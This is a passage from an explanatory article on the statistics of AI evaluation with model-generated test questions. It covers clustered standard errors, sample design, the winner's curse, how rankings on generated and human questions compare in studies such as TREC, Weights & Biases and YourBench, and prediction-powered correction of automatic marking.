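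clustered error = √(ordinary error² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions. The sum runs over every pair of different questions from the same document, counting each pair in both orders. If both scores are above the average, or both are below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the error grows.

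A shortcut that gives almost the same result is to square the difference between each document's actual and expected number of correct answers, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by n. In this invented example, the average is 80%, so the expected number is four out of five.

| Correct out of five | Documents | Difference squared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
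| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The squares add up to 36, so the clustered error is 6/100, or 6.0 points, compared with an ordinary error of 4.0. Nearly half of the 36 comes from the one document where the system failed every question.

Miller compared the two errors on three existing tests, using results from Anthropic's models.

| Test | What a group shares | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
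| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | A passage to read | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths question, in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage to read | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

The 9,622 DROP questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. If all the groups in a test were the same size, these ratios would imply an r of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Unequal groups also raise the clustered error, so the true correlations may be somewhat lower.

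Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from GSM-Symbolic, a large set of school maths problems with many variants made from templates. For each design, Qiu drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems and recorded how much one small model's score varied.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
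| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the true score about half the time. The correlation was 0.74, probably higher than for most generated tests, because variants of one template resemble each other more than five questions about a help page do. On SWE-bench Verified, where Qiu grouped programming tasks by the software project they came from, the typical correlation was only 0.034. None of these tests uses questions that a model wrote from documents, so a developer should calculate the error from the test's own results rather than assume a value such as 0.3.

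### Claims about a single document

Asking one question about each of many documents gives a precise overall score but almost no information about any particular document. Even five questions are too few to judge performance on one document. If the chatbot answers all five questions about moving house correctly, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, even though five correct answers don't prove that the chatbot never makes a mistake on that page.

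*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains why the ordinary confidence interval is unreliable on small tests. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages follow a bell curve when there are enough independent questions. With few questions they don't, and the formula also has to estimate the spread from the same few results. In simulated tests where the true accuracy was known, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer.

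They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed score, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 57% to 100% for five correct answers out of five, and from 23% to 88% for three out of five. So if the chatbot gets five out of five on the moving-house page and three out of five on the router page, the company has little reason to think the router page is the problem.

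The company could also mislead itself by looking for the page where the chatbot does worst. Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 pages, and each page has five independent questions. On average, the chatbot will still get two or fewer questions right on about one page by chance.

When all n answers are correct, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84), which is 84% for 20 questions and 93% for 50. A passage of three sentences doesn't contain enough material for 50 different questions, so a confident claim about a short page may be impossible.

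### When there are too few documents

The clustered error depends on an estimate of how much documents differ from one another, and that estimate tends to be too low when there are few documents. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, well above the 20 documents in the example.

Resampling doesn't solve the problem. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, repeatedly redraws whole groups of questions and measures how much the score changes. When Qiu tried this on the small tests, the 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with 10. For SWE-bench tests, they contained it 53% of the time when the questions came from two software projects and 0% when they came from one, since a single project contains no information about differences between projects.

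Qiu's alternative is to take r from earlier results and multiply the ordinary error by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered maths tests and to about 95% on SWE-bench. The company could use results from an earlier version of its chatbot, preferably with several questions on each of at least 15 documents. But it shouldn't use a value from somebody else's test without checking it. On SWE-bench, r ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most systems. Kalton, Brick and Lê give the same warning about household surveys in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*.

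Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model for clustered questions. The system has an overall accuracy θ, and its accuracy on each document varies around θ. A second number, d, controls how much it varies, and a large d means that the system does about equally well on every document. The calculation has three steps:

1. A program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from broad starting distributions.
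2. For each pair, it calculates how likely the observed numbers of correct answers per document would be.
3. It redraws from the pairs in proportion to that likelihood. The middle 95% of the resulting θ values form the interval.

In their simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage at every test size. The simulations favoured it somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the values of d from the same starting distribution that the method uses. They checked other distributions of θ, but apparently not of d. In this model r equals 1/(1 + d), and the starting distribution gives only a 10% chance that r is below 0.3, so the interval would probably be too wide for a test with few documents and a correlation near 0.03.

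### When the test covers every document

Everything so far treats the documents as a sample from a much larger collection. A company with only 20 help pages can test all of them, and then the choice of pages adds no uncertainty. Qiu's formula takes this into account. If a program can write as many questions as needed, a simplified version is:

variance = (1 − t/T) × B/t + W/(t × m)

The test uses t of the collection's T documents, with m questions on each. B is the variance between documents, or r × p(1 − p), and W is the variance within them, or (1 − r) × p(1 − p). With the earlier figures (20 documents, five questions each, 80% correct and r = 0.3), the standard error depends on the size of the collection:

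- 5.9 points if the 20 documents come from a very large collection
- 4.8 points if they come from a collection of 40
- 3.3 points if they are the whole collection

The last figure is lower than the ordinary error of 4.0 points because the test is certain to include both the easy and the hard pages. But it applies only to the current pages. If the company wants to know how the chatbot will do on pages it writes next year, the 20 pages are again a sample, and the error is again 5.9 points.

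### How many questions to write per document

A new document usually adds more information than another question about an old one, but it may also cost more. Yansaneh gives a formula for the number of questions per document that makes the overall score most precise for a fixed budget:

best m = √((cost per document ÷ cost per question) × (1 − r)/r)

Suppose a reviewer at the broadband company needs ten minutes to read a document and two minutes to check each question and its answer key. The ratio of reading time to checking time is 5, and if r is 0.3, the formula gives 3.4 questions per document. The table shows what 20 hours of reviewing would yield, again assuming 80% correct and a large collection.

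| Questions per document | Documents | Questions | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 75 | 225 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 24 | 480 | 4.7 |

Three to five questions per document work about equally well, but the test with the most questions has the largest error. If nobody reviews the questions, adding a document takes little more work than adding a question, and the best number per document falls to one or two.

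The same formula gives much larger numbers for household surveys. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, found an average correlation of only 0.06 across 48 surveys. Reaching a new area often cost 20 to 25 times as much as another interview, which made 18 to 20 women per area the best choice. A developer rarely faces such a high cost ratio, unless each document has to be read by an expert such as a lawyer.

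The formula optimizes only the overall score. A company that also wants a score for one important page should write many questions about that page and report their results separately.

### Fixed quotas and bias

More questions, and especially more documents, reduce noise but not bias, such as the 37-point inflation in the Warsaw study.

How a developer divides questions among documents can itself bias the score. Suppose the broadband company has 90 short pages of one chunk each and ten long handbooks of 20 chunks each. The chatbot answers 90% of questions about the short pages correctly and 60% of those about the handbooks. With five questions per document, the handbooks get 10% of the questions and the score is 87%. But the handbooks contain 200 of the 290 chunks, and if the developer assigned questions in proportion to length, the score would be 69%.

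Qiu saw a smaller effect of this kind on SWE-bench. Choosing software projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each had, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points.

Survey designers can keep a fixed number of interviews per village without this bias, by choosing villages with probability proportional to their size. For a generated test, the expected number of questions about any one chunk is then:

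(documents drawn × document's chunks ÷ all chunks) × (questions per document ÷ document's chunks)

The document's length cancels out, so every chunk gets the same expected number of questions. The company should split very long documents, such as the handbooks in the example, into sections before drawing, much as survey designers split very large areas. Otherwise, each handbook would come up 1.4 times on average in 20 draws.

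This makes the test represent the text, but the text may still not match what customers ask about. If the company knows how often people visit each page, it could use visits as the measure of size. Visits are probably a better guide than length, though they aren't the same as questions to a chatbot.

A developer with a finished test can instead weight the results to balance the sources. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a test about gaps in research plans, reports both its ordinary score and a source-balanced score, with intervals that account for clustering. If the two scores differ a lot, a few heavily represented sources are having a large effect on the ordinary score.

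### Near-duplicate questions

A model that has to write ten questions about a three-sentence passage will soon repeat itself. For example, the same sentence answers both "How much notice must a customer give before moving?" and "How many days in advance should a customer report a move?" A chatbot will usually get both right or both wrong, so the second question adds little beyond a different phrasing.

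Near-duplicates within a document raise r, and the clustered error accounts for this if there are enough documents, but it does not account for duplicates across documents. If the notice period appears on the moving-house page, in the terms and in a list of common questions, the program may write three questions about it and treat the results as independent. This could happen often in annual reports, where Cho and Lee found that 63% of facts also appeared in another chunk. The developer can group the questions by fact, or merge documents that share many facts into one group, before calculating the error.

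Repeated questions also distort the average, because the chatbot's result on the notice period counts three times. When people appear more than once on a survey's list, Yansaneh describes counting only one entry or reducing the weight of each. A developer can do the same with questions, but if the rewordings test whether the system handles different phrasing, the developer should keep all three and give each a third of the weight.

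Running the same question several times also doesn't add new questions. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question before calculating the error, which reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

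### Comparing systems and choosing the best

When two systems answer the same questions, the developer should calculate the standard error from the difference in their scores on each question, because much of the noise cancels out. In the example with 20 documents, each system's score has a standard error of 5.9 points. The standard error of the difference would be 8.4 points if the systems answered different questions from different documents, but it is 5.9 points if they answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller applies the same clustering method to the per-question differences.

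Even so, detecting a small difference takes many questions. In Miller's example, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With a design effect of 2.2, it needs about 2,130 questions from 426 documents.

Trying many configurations and reporting the best score causes a further error, always upwards on average. The winner is partly better and partly lucky, and its score includes the luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement:

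overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across configurations, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor κ depends on the number of configurations and is about 1.42 for eight.

Suppose the company tries eight chatbot settings on its 20 documents, and all eight are equally good. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, chance alone spreads them with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The highest-scoring setting will look about 6 points better than it is. With 100 documents and one question each, the overstatement would be about 4 points. A larger test reduces this bias but not the biases from borrowed wording or topic shares.

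In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured the effect with eight settings of one language model, which differed in randomness, in the number of worked examples in the prompt and in whether the model reasoned step by step. The table shows the average number of points by which the winner's score exceeded the best setting's true accuracy over 20,000 small tests.

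| Question set | Same 64 questions for all settings | Eight separate questions for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| MATH-500 | 1.2 | 13.7 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Both designs use 64 questions in total, and sharing them avoids most of the overstatement. However, testing each setting on all 64 questions instead of eight means generating and marking 512 answers instead of 64. The shared test also led to a reasonably good choice, with the winner's true accuracy less than a point below the best available. But Viakhirev and colleagues drew every question independently. The overstatement would probably be larger with several questions per document, as in most generated tests.

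The simplest remedy is to score the winning setting again on new questions, which a model can write in minutes. These questions should come from documents that were not used to choose the setting. Otherwise, if it won because it happened to suit those 20 documents, its new score will still be somewhat inflated.

This separation is easy to get wrong. Qiu first divided the maths templates into two sets, one for estimating r and one for checking the estimate, but templates in both sets turned out to come from the same original questions. The main results held after Qiu divided the templates by original question. But for a score that gave the model 16 attempts per problem, the coverage of the corrected intervals fell from 80% to 76% on the tests with ten templates, perhaps partly because the set for estimating r now contained fewer distinct questions. Similarly, a company that holds back its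 moving-house page for the final test should also hold back any other page that repeats the same rules.

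## How generated tests compare with human questions

Testing the winning setting on fresh documents shows how much of its lead was luck, but not how it would do on real users' questions. Finding that out requires running the same systems on both generated questions and questions from people, as Kucia and Gawlik did. The comparison shows whether generated questions raise or lower the scores and whether they change the systems' ranking.

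Most of these studies measure agreement in order with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 if two tests rank the systems identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. At 0.8, the two rankings order one in ten pairs of systems differently.

### Search settings and answering models

Van Elburg and colleagues compared human and generated questions on four collections: the public sets SQuAD and ASQA, and the documents behind two company chatbots, Launchpad and Sales. They took 94 to 100 human questions for each collection and had GPT-4o write 100 more from its documents. The systems consistently scored higher on the generated questions.

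One likely reason is that the generated questions were more specific. The human questions in ASQA are ambiguous on purpose. For example, the answer to how many state parks there are in Virginia depends on the year. GPT-4o, by contrast, generated a question about which award a named actor won at a named film festival.

Two experiments compared how generated and human questions rank systems. The first kept GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and varied the search, which returned one, five, or ten chunks, or ten with no minimum similarity to the question. The two sets of rankings mostly agreed. Average tau was 0.84 for answers scored with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the answer key, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the key.

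This was a fairly easy test to pass, because four systems make only six pairs and a random order would reach a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. Systems that received more text also tended to score higher on both kinds of question, so the generated tests mainly had to reproduce that simple pattern.

The agreement nearly disappeared for Context Precision (average tau 0.08), in which a language model judges how well the search puts relevant chunks near the top. Every setting scored high on the generated questions because the top chunk was often enough to answer them, but the one-chunk system did clearly worse on most of the human sets. A developer who relied on this measure could have concluded that users would need only one chunk.

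The second experiment kept the search fixed and compared five answering models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The rankings from generated and human questions often disagreed, and tau was negative for several combinations of collection and measure. They also disagreed on measures that don't use an answer key, so faulty keys can't be the whole explanation. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the models' different styles made them more sensitive to how a question was worded, and that questions written by GPT-4o may have favoured GPT-4o. Refusals may also have contributed, because a refused question scored zero on every quality measure. Vague human questions probably draw more refusals from cautious models than from less cautious ones.

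The human question sets also have weaknesses. Experts made the answer keys for Launchpad and Sales by editing the chatbots' own answers, so the keys may favour models that write like those chatbots. An expert also removed Launchpad queries that seemed irrelevant or made no sense. Each set has about 100 questions, so chance could easily reorder models of similar quality. The results are a good reason to distrust a generated test for choosing an answering model, but they don't show how often using one would lead to the wrong choice.

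### When the order holds but the margins shrink

*Generative Benchmarking*, by Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, compared four embedding models for search on queries to a support chatbot for Weights & Biases, a platform for AI developers. The study is a joint project of that company and Chroma, which sells search software and promotes the generator used in the study. Chroma therefore has an interest in generated tests looking reliable, but it doesn't make any of the four models.

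The researchers started with 2,003 different queries from the chatbot's users and checked 693 by hand. They found answering documents for 560 and left the other 133 out of the scores. They also gave more weight to queries on common topics. For the generated test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one query for each of 8,490 documents. Its prompt included a description of the chatbot and sample user queries.

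The table gives the scores in per cent. Each query had one labelled document, so Recall@10 is the same as Hit@10.

| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | nDCG@10, real | nDCG@10, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| voyage-3-large | 67.0 | 67.9 | 40.2 | 51.2 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 55.2 | 60.2 | 35.6 | 45.4 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 34.1 | 38.9 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 43.9 | 53.0 | 28.2 | 39.7 |

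The generated queries inflate Recall@10 by 0.9 to 9.1 points, but the systems rank in the same order by that measure on both tests. They inflate nDCG@10, which also depends on how high the document ranks, by 4.8 to 11.5 points. So even where the systems found the right documents about as often for generated queries as for real ones, they tended to rank them higher for the generated queries.

The two lowest-scoring models swap places by nDCG@10 between the real and generated queries. On the real queries, jina-embeddings-v3 led text-embedding-3-small by 5.9 points on nDCG@10 and 7.2 points on Recall@10. Hong and colleagues play down the swap because the two models' scores are close, but that is true only on the generated queries. A developer with only the generated test would have seen no reason to prefer jina-embeddings-v3.

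Hong and colleagues also tried a plain prompt that contained only the document. Embedding models scored higher on the resulting queries than on real ones, but their ranking was similar. The scores appear only in a chart, so the size of the effect is hard to state. The fuller prompt added the description and the sample queries at the same time, so the experiment can't show which one helped. If the samples helped most, a company that hasn't launched its chatbot would first have to collect some real queries.

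The pattern was much the same on nine public question sets. Across these sets, only one of 66 pairs of embedding models reversed its order when ranked by how often the right document came first (another pair was tied on the existing questions). But the margins often shrank. On a set of medical questions, text-embedding-3-large led text-embedding-3-small by 16.3 points with the existing questions and by 2.5 with the generated ones. A developer relying on the generated questions could have wrongly decided that the larger model wasn't worth its price, even though they ranked the two models correctly.

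Generated queries didn't always inflate scores. They raised scores by 14 to 23 points on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but lowered them by about a point for three of the four models on Persian Wikipedia.

### Questions reproduced from memory

Another problem with using public question sets for comparison is that the question-writing model may have seen them in training. When Hong and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet passages from public sets with the plain prompt, some of its questions matched existing ones word for word, including a 19-word question about modifications to a rifle. For English Wikipedia, 12% of the generated questions were nearly identical in meaning to the existing question about the same passage (embedding similarity above 0.9).

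Not all of these matches come from memory, because almost anyone who reads a paragraph about where *Deliverance* was filmed will ask where it was filmed. But a match of 19 identical words is unlikely to be a coincidence.

If a model reproduces part of the human test, the two tests will agree partly because they share questions. To avoid this on the public sets, the researchers put the existing question in the prompt and asked for a different one. This lowered the average similarity on English Wikipedia from 0.72 to 0.63. But the existing question also gave the model an example of the style to match, which a developer with only private documents can't provide. The rankings from the two tests agreed closely on these nine sets, but they may agree less closely for that developer.

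### Harder questions can also keep the order

Generated questions can be harder than human ones and still rank systems correctly. *YourBench* rebuilt seven MMLU subjects by generating new multiple-choice questions from documents on the same subjects, then tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on both versions. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the published scores for each subject.

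| Subject | MMLU | Generated questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social science | 83.4 | 47.7 |
| World religions | 81.1 | 52.7 |
| Astronomy | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| International law | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Nutrition | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Anatomy | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Virology | 51.4 | 57.8 |

The generated questions were harder overall, with an average score of 64.7% against 73.1% on the human questions. But social science and world religions account for nearly all of the difference, and in three subjects the generated questions were easier. A developer couldn't use these results to predict whether scores in a new subject would rise or fall, or by how much.

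The models' overall averages were still in the same order on both tests, but three of the models were nearly tied on the generated questions. Llama 3 70B, Qwen1 72B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3% on those questions, compared with 83.4%, 80.3% and 77.6% on MMLU. The standard error of each generated average is about one point, so another sample of questions could easily have changed the order of these three.

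Much of the compression comes from social science, where six of the eight models scored between 48% and 53% on the generated questions. A ceiling like this could come from wrong answer keys, which would mean the test is faulty, or from questions that none of the models could answer, in which case the test is too hard to show differences between these models.

### What reverses an order

Generated questions change one system's lead over another only if they bias the two scores by different amounts. They reverse the order only if they favor the weaker system by more than the stronger one's real lead. The table applies this to the Weights & Biases and Warsaw results, in percentage points.

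| Comparison | Real lead | Difference in bias | Generated lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| voyage-3-large over text-embedding-3-large, Recall@10 | 11.8 | −4.1 | 7.7 |
| text-embedding-3-large over jina-embeddings-v3, Recall@10 | 4.1 | +2.9 | 7.0 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 over text-embedding-3-small, Recall@10 | 7.2 | −7.0 | 0.2 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 over text-embedding-3-small, nDCG@10 | 5.9 | −6.7 | −0.8 |
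| Warsaw hybrid over dense search in the same database, Hit@5 | −1.8 | +6.5 | 4.7 |

Every row shows a difference in bias of 3 to 7 points. Whether the systems kept their order depended mostly on how far apart they really were. As a rough guide from these few cases, a 12-point lead on a generated test is probably real, while a 5-point lead could disappear or reverse.

The differences should be smaller when the systems work alike. Two versions of the same dense search will both do better on precise questions than on vague ones. But a system with keyword matching also benefits from long questions, and answering models differ in style and in how readily they refuse, so changing the questions can affect each one differently.

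A high tau often depends as much on the systems being compared as on the test. If a developer adds a few very weak systems, both tests will rank them last and tau will rise, even though the generated test is no better at separating the leading candidates.

### Do generated queries favour related models?

The largest comparison by number of systems comes from TREC, an annual series of search evaluations run by NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 35 systems searched 138 million passages using 82 queries. Bing users had typed 51 of the queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, a smaller language model, wrote 13. NIST's assessors judged the results for every query.

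The systems ranked similarly on real and generated queries, with a tau of 0.85, meaning about 8% of system pairs changed order. But the systems' overall nDCG@10 scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.70, so many pairs would have been easy to order correctly.

The generated queries had also been through more preparation than most developers would attempt. GPT-4 rated the source passages and the organisers dropped the unclear ones. They also chose T5 queries that matched earlier real queries in length and in the number of words shared with the passage. The assessors then kept 13 of the 48 T5 queries they considered and 18 of the 49 from GPT-4, but they also kept only 51 of 147 real queries, so the rejections don't show that the discarded generated queries were worse than real ones. The assessors rejected queries that didn't look reasonable or that had too few or too many relevant passages.

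When people judged the results, T5's queries were harder than real ones for every type of system, while GPT-4's queries slightly inflated the scores of systems that used GPT models.

In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) used the same queries and 31 of the systems to examine who should judge the results. They compared the ranking from real queries with three rankings from the generated queries.

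| How the generated queries' results were judged | Tau |
| --- | --- |
| By NIST's assessors | 0.82 |
| By GPT-4 | 0.86 |
| Only the source passage counted as relevant | 0.16 |

The last row is worrying because many generated tests count only the source passage as correct. A tau of 0.16 means 42% of pairs were in the wrong order, not much better than a random ranking. This collection is an extreme case, since the assessors found over 70 passages per generated query that were at least related to it. With only 31 queries and one correct passage for each, the ranking would also be noisy. A help site with one page per subject should be affected much less, but the result shows that a good set of queries can produce a nearly random ranking if the relevance labels are too narrow.

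GPT-4 agreed only modestly with the assessors on individual passages. For generated queries, it gave the top grade to just 28% of the passages that the assessors had graded "perfectly relevant". It still ranked the systems well, presumably because many of its errors affected all of them alike. Its tau was slightly higher than the assessors', but the difference is only about 10 of 465 pairs of systems, which is too small to show that GPT-4 is the better judge.

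The 2024 paper found "little to no bias" towards systems that used the same language model as the test. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-based systems gained an advantage when GPT-4 wrote the queries and when it judged the results. Both papers used the same 82 queries, so their findings differ because of the analysis.

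In their 2025 paper, Rahmani and colleagues fit a statistical model to 5,740 scores, one for each combination of 35 systems, 82 queries and two judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-based systems gained 0.032 more in average precision than traditional systems did. They also gained 0.018 more in nDCG, but that difference could be due to chance. Both effects are small compared with the differences between the best and worst systems, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons.

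This analysis only partly separates the effect of GPT-4's judging from that of its queries. It estimates that GPT-4's queries raised nDCG by 0.059 when people judged the results. It has no term for whether those queries helped GPT-based systems more than others, so the evidence for that bias is a set of scatter plots.

Even the 0.059 is uncertain because there are so few queries. The paper reports a standard error of 0.013, from a model that accounts for differences between systems but not for each query appearing 70 times in the data. This is the same clustering problem as before, with queries in place of documents. If average scores vary by about 0.2 from query to query, the standard error for comparing GPT-4's 18 queries with the other 64 would be around 0.05, nearly as large as the effect.

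So the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both measured a small effect in a small test, which one called negligible and the other called a bias. They also share several researchers with the official overview, so the three papers amount to one piece of evidence about systems from 2023. That evidence makes severe favouritism in search unlikely, but it can't exclude a self-bias of a few points, which would decide a close contest.

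### Subtracting a measured gap

A developer who has some real questions might use them to correct scores on generated ones. The simplest correction is to measure the gap between the two scores for one system and subtract it from the other systems' generated scores. Suppose the Warsaw faculty had tried only its fastest system, dense search with ChromaDB, on the students' questions. That system scored 0.820 on generated questions and 0.527 on real ones, a gap of 0.293. The table uses this gap to predict the other two systems' scores on the students' questions.

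| System | Generated score | Predicted real score | Actual real score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, Qdrant database | 0.849 | 0.556 | 0.545 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant database | 0.896 | 0.603 | 0.527 |

The prediction is close for the other dense system and 7.6 points too high for the hybrid. The method assumes that every system has the same gap, but the hybrid's gap was 0.369. Assuming equal ratios instead predicts 0.576 for the hybrid, which is still 4.9 points too high.

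The same correction fails even among dense embedding models in the Weights & Biases data. Recall@10 for voyage-3-large was 0.9 points higher on generated questions than on real ones. Subtracting 0.9 points from text-embedding-3-small's score on generated questions gives a predicted score of 52.1% on real questions, but its actual score was 43.9%.

The gap was measured on a small set of questions, so chance adds to the error. In Warsaw, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 22 to 37 points. The hybrid's error of 7.6 points corresponds to only 12 or 13 of the 165 student questions, so part of it may be due to chance.

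Subtracting one number from every score also leaves the order unchanged. The hybrid, the slowest system, would still come first, and the faculty would still choose it. If the faculty already had the students' questions and their source pages, it would do better to run all three systems on those questions. The hybrid would need less than eight minutes at 2.7 seconds per query. A measured gap is more useful for a minor update to the same system, when there is reason to think the gap hasn't changed much.

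### Correcting the marking

People may also need to read and mark the answers, which takes far longer than running the system. Prediction-powered inference reduces this work by combining a few human marks with many automatic ones. For an average score, the formula is:

corrected score = judge's average on all unmarked answers + (human average − judge's average on the human-marked answers)

Suppose a language model judges 2,000 of the broadband chatbot's answers and passes 80%. People mark another 200 answers and pass 140 (70%), while the model passes 152 of the same 200 (76%). The model's pass rate is 6 points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 6 points from the original 80% gives a corrected score of 74%.

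The correction comes from only 200 answers, but it can be fairly precise because the judge and the people usually agree. Its standard error depends on both sets:

standard error = √(variance of judge's marks / number of unmarked answers + variance of (human mark − judge's mark) / number of human-marked answers)

If the judge and the human markers disagree on 20 of the 200 answers, the corrected score has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 points using the human marks alone. A poor judge would disagree more often and save less work, but its errors would not bias the corrected score, provided both sets were random samples of the same chatbot's answers to the same kind of questions.

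Saad-Falcon and colleagues use this method in ARES to correct their judge models. They found that they needed at least 150 marked examples, and they used 300 in most experiments. In one test, they used six existing question sets and two measures of quality to build nine artificial systems with true accuracies from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. The correction raised the average tau from 0.88 to 0.92. It put one more of the 36 pairs of systems in the right order in eight of the twelve rankings and made no difference in the other four.

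For ten real systems, the corrected 95% intervals were about 6 to 7 points wide and contained the true score at least 95% of the time. The trained judges did badly when the task changed a lot. Judges trained on an English question set ranked systems with a tau of only 0.33 in other languages and 0.28 on code, even with the correction.

These results don't show whether generated questions resemble users' questions. ARES uses generated questions to train its judges, but the systems under test answer questions from existing sets. Prediction-powered inference corrects errors in marking, not bias in the choice of questions. If the 2,200 broadband answers all responded to generated questions, the 74% score is corrected for marking errors but still contains every bias from topics, wording and missing refusals.

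Using real questions only for the human-marked part doesn't solve this. Suppose the chatbot does much worse on customers' questions, and that of 200 answers to them, people pass 54% and the judge passes 60%. The judge's pass rate is again 6 points too high. If the 2,000 unmarked answers are still responses to generated questions, and the judge passes 80% of those answers, the formula subtracts 6 points and again gives 74%, which is 20 points above the 54% that people passed. To estimate the score with customers, the company needs both sets of answers to come from customers' questions.
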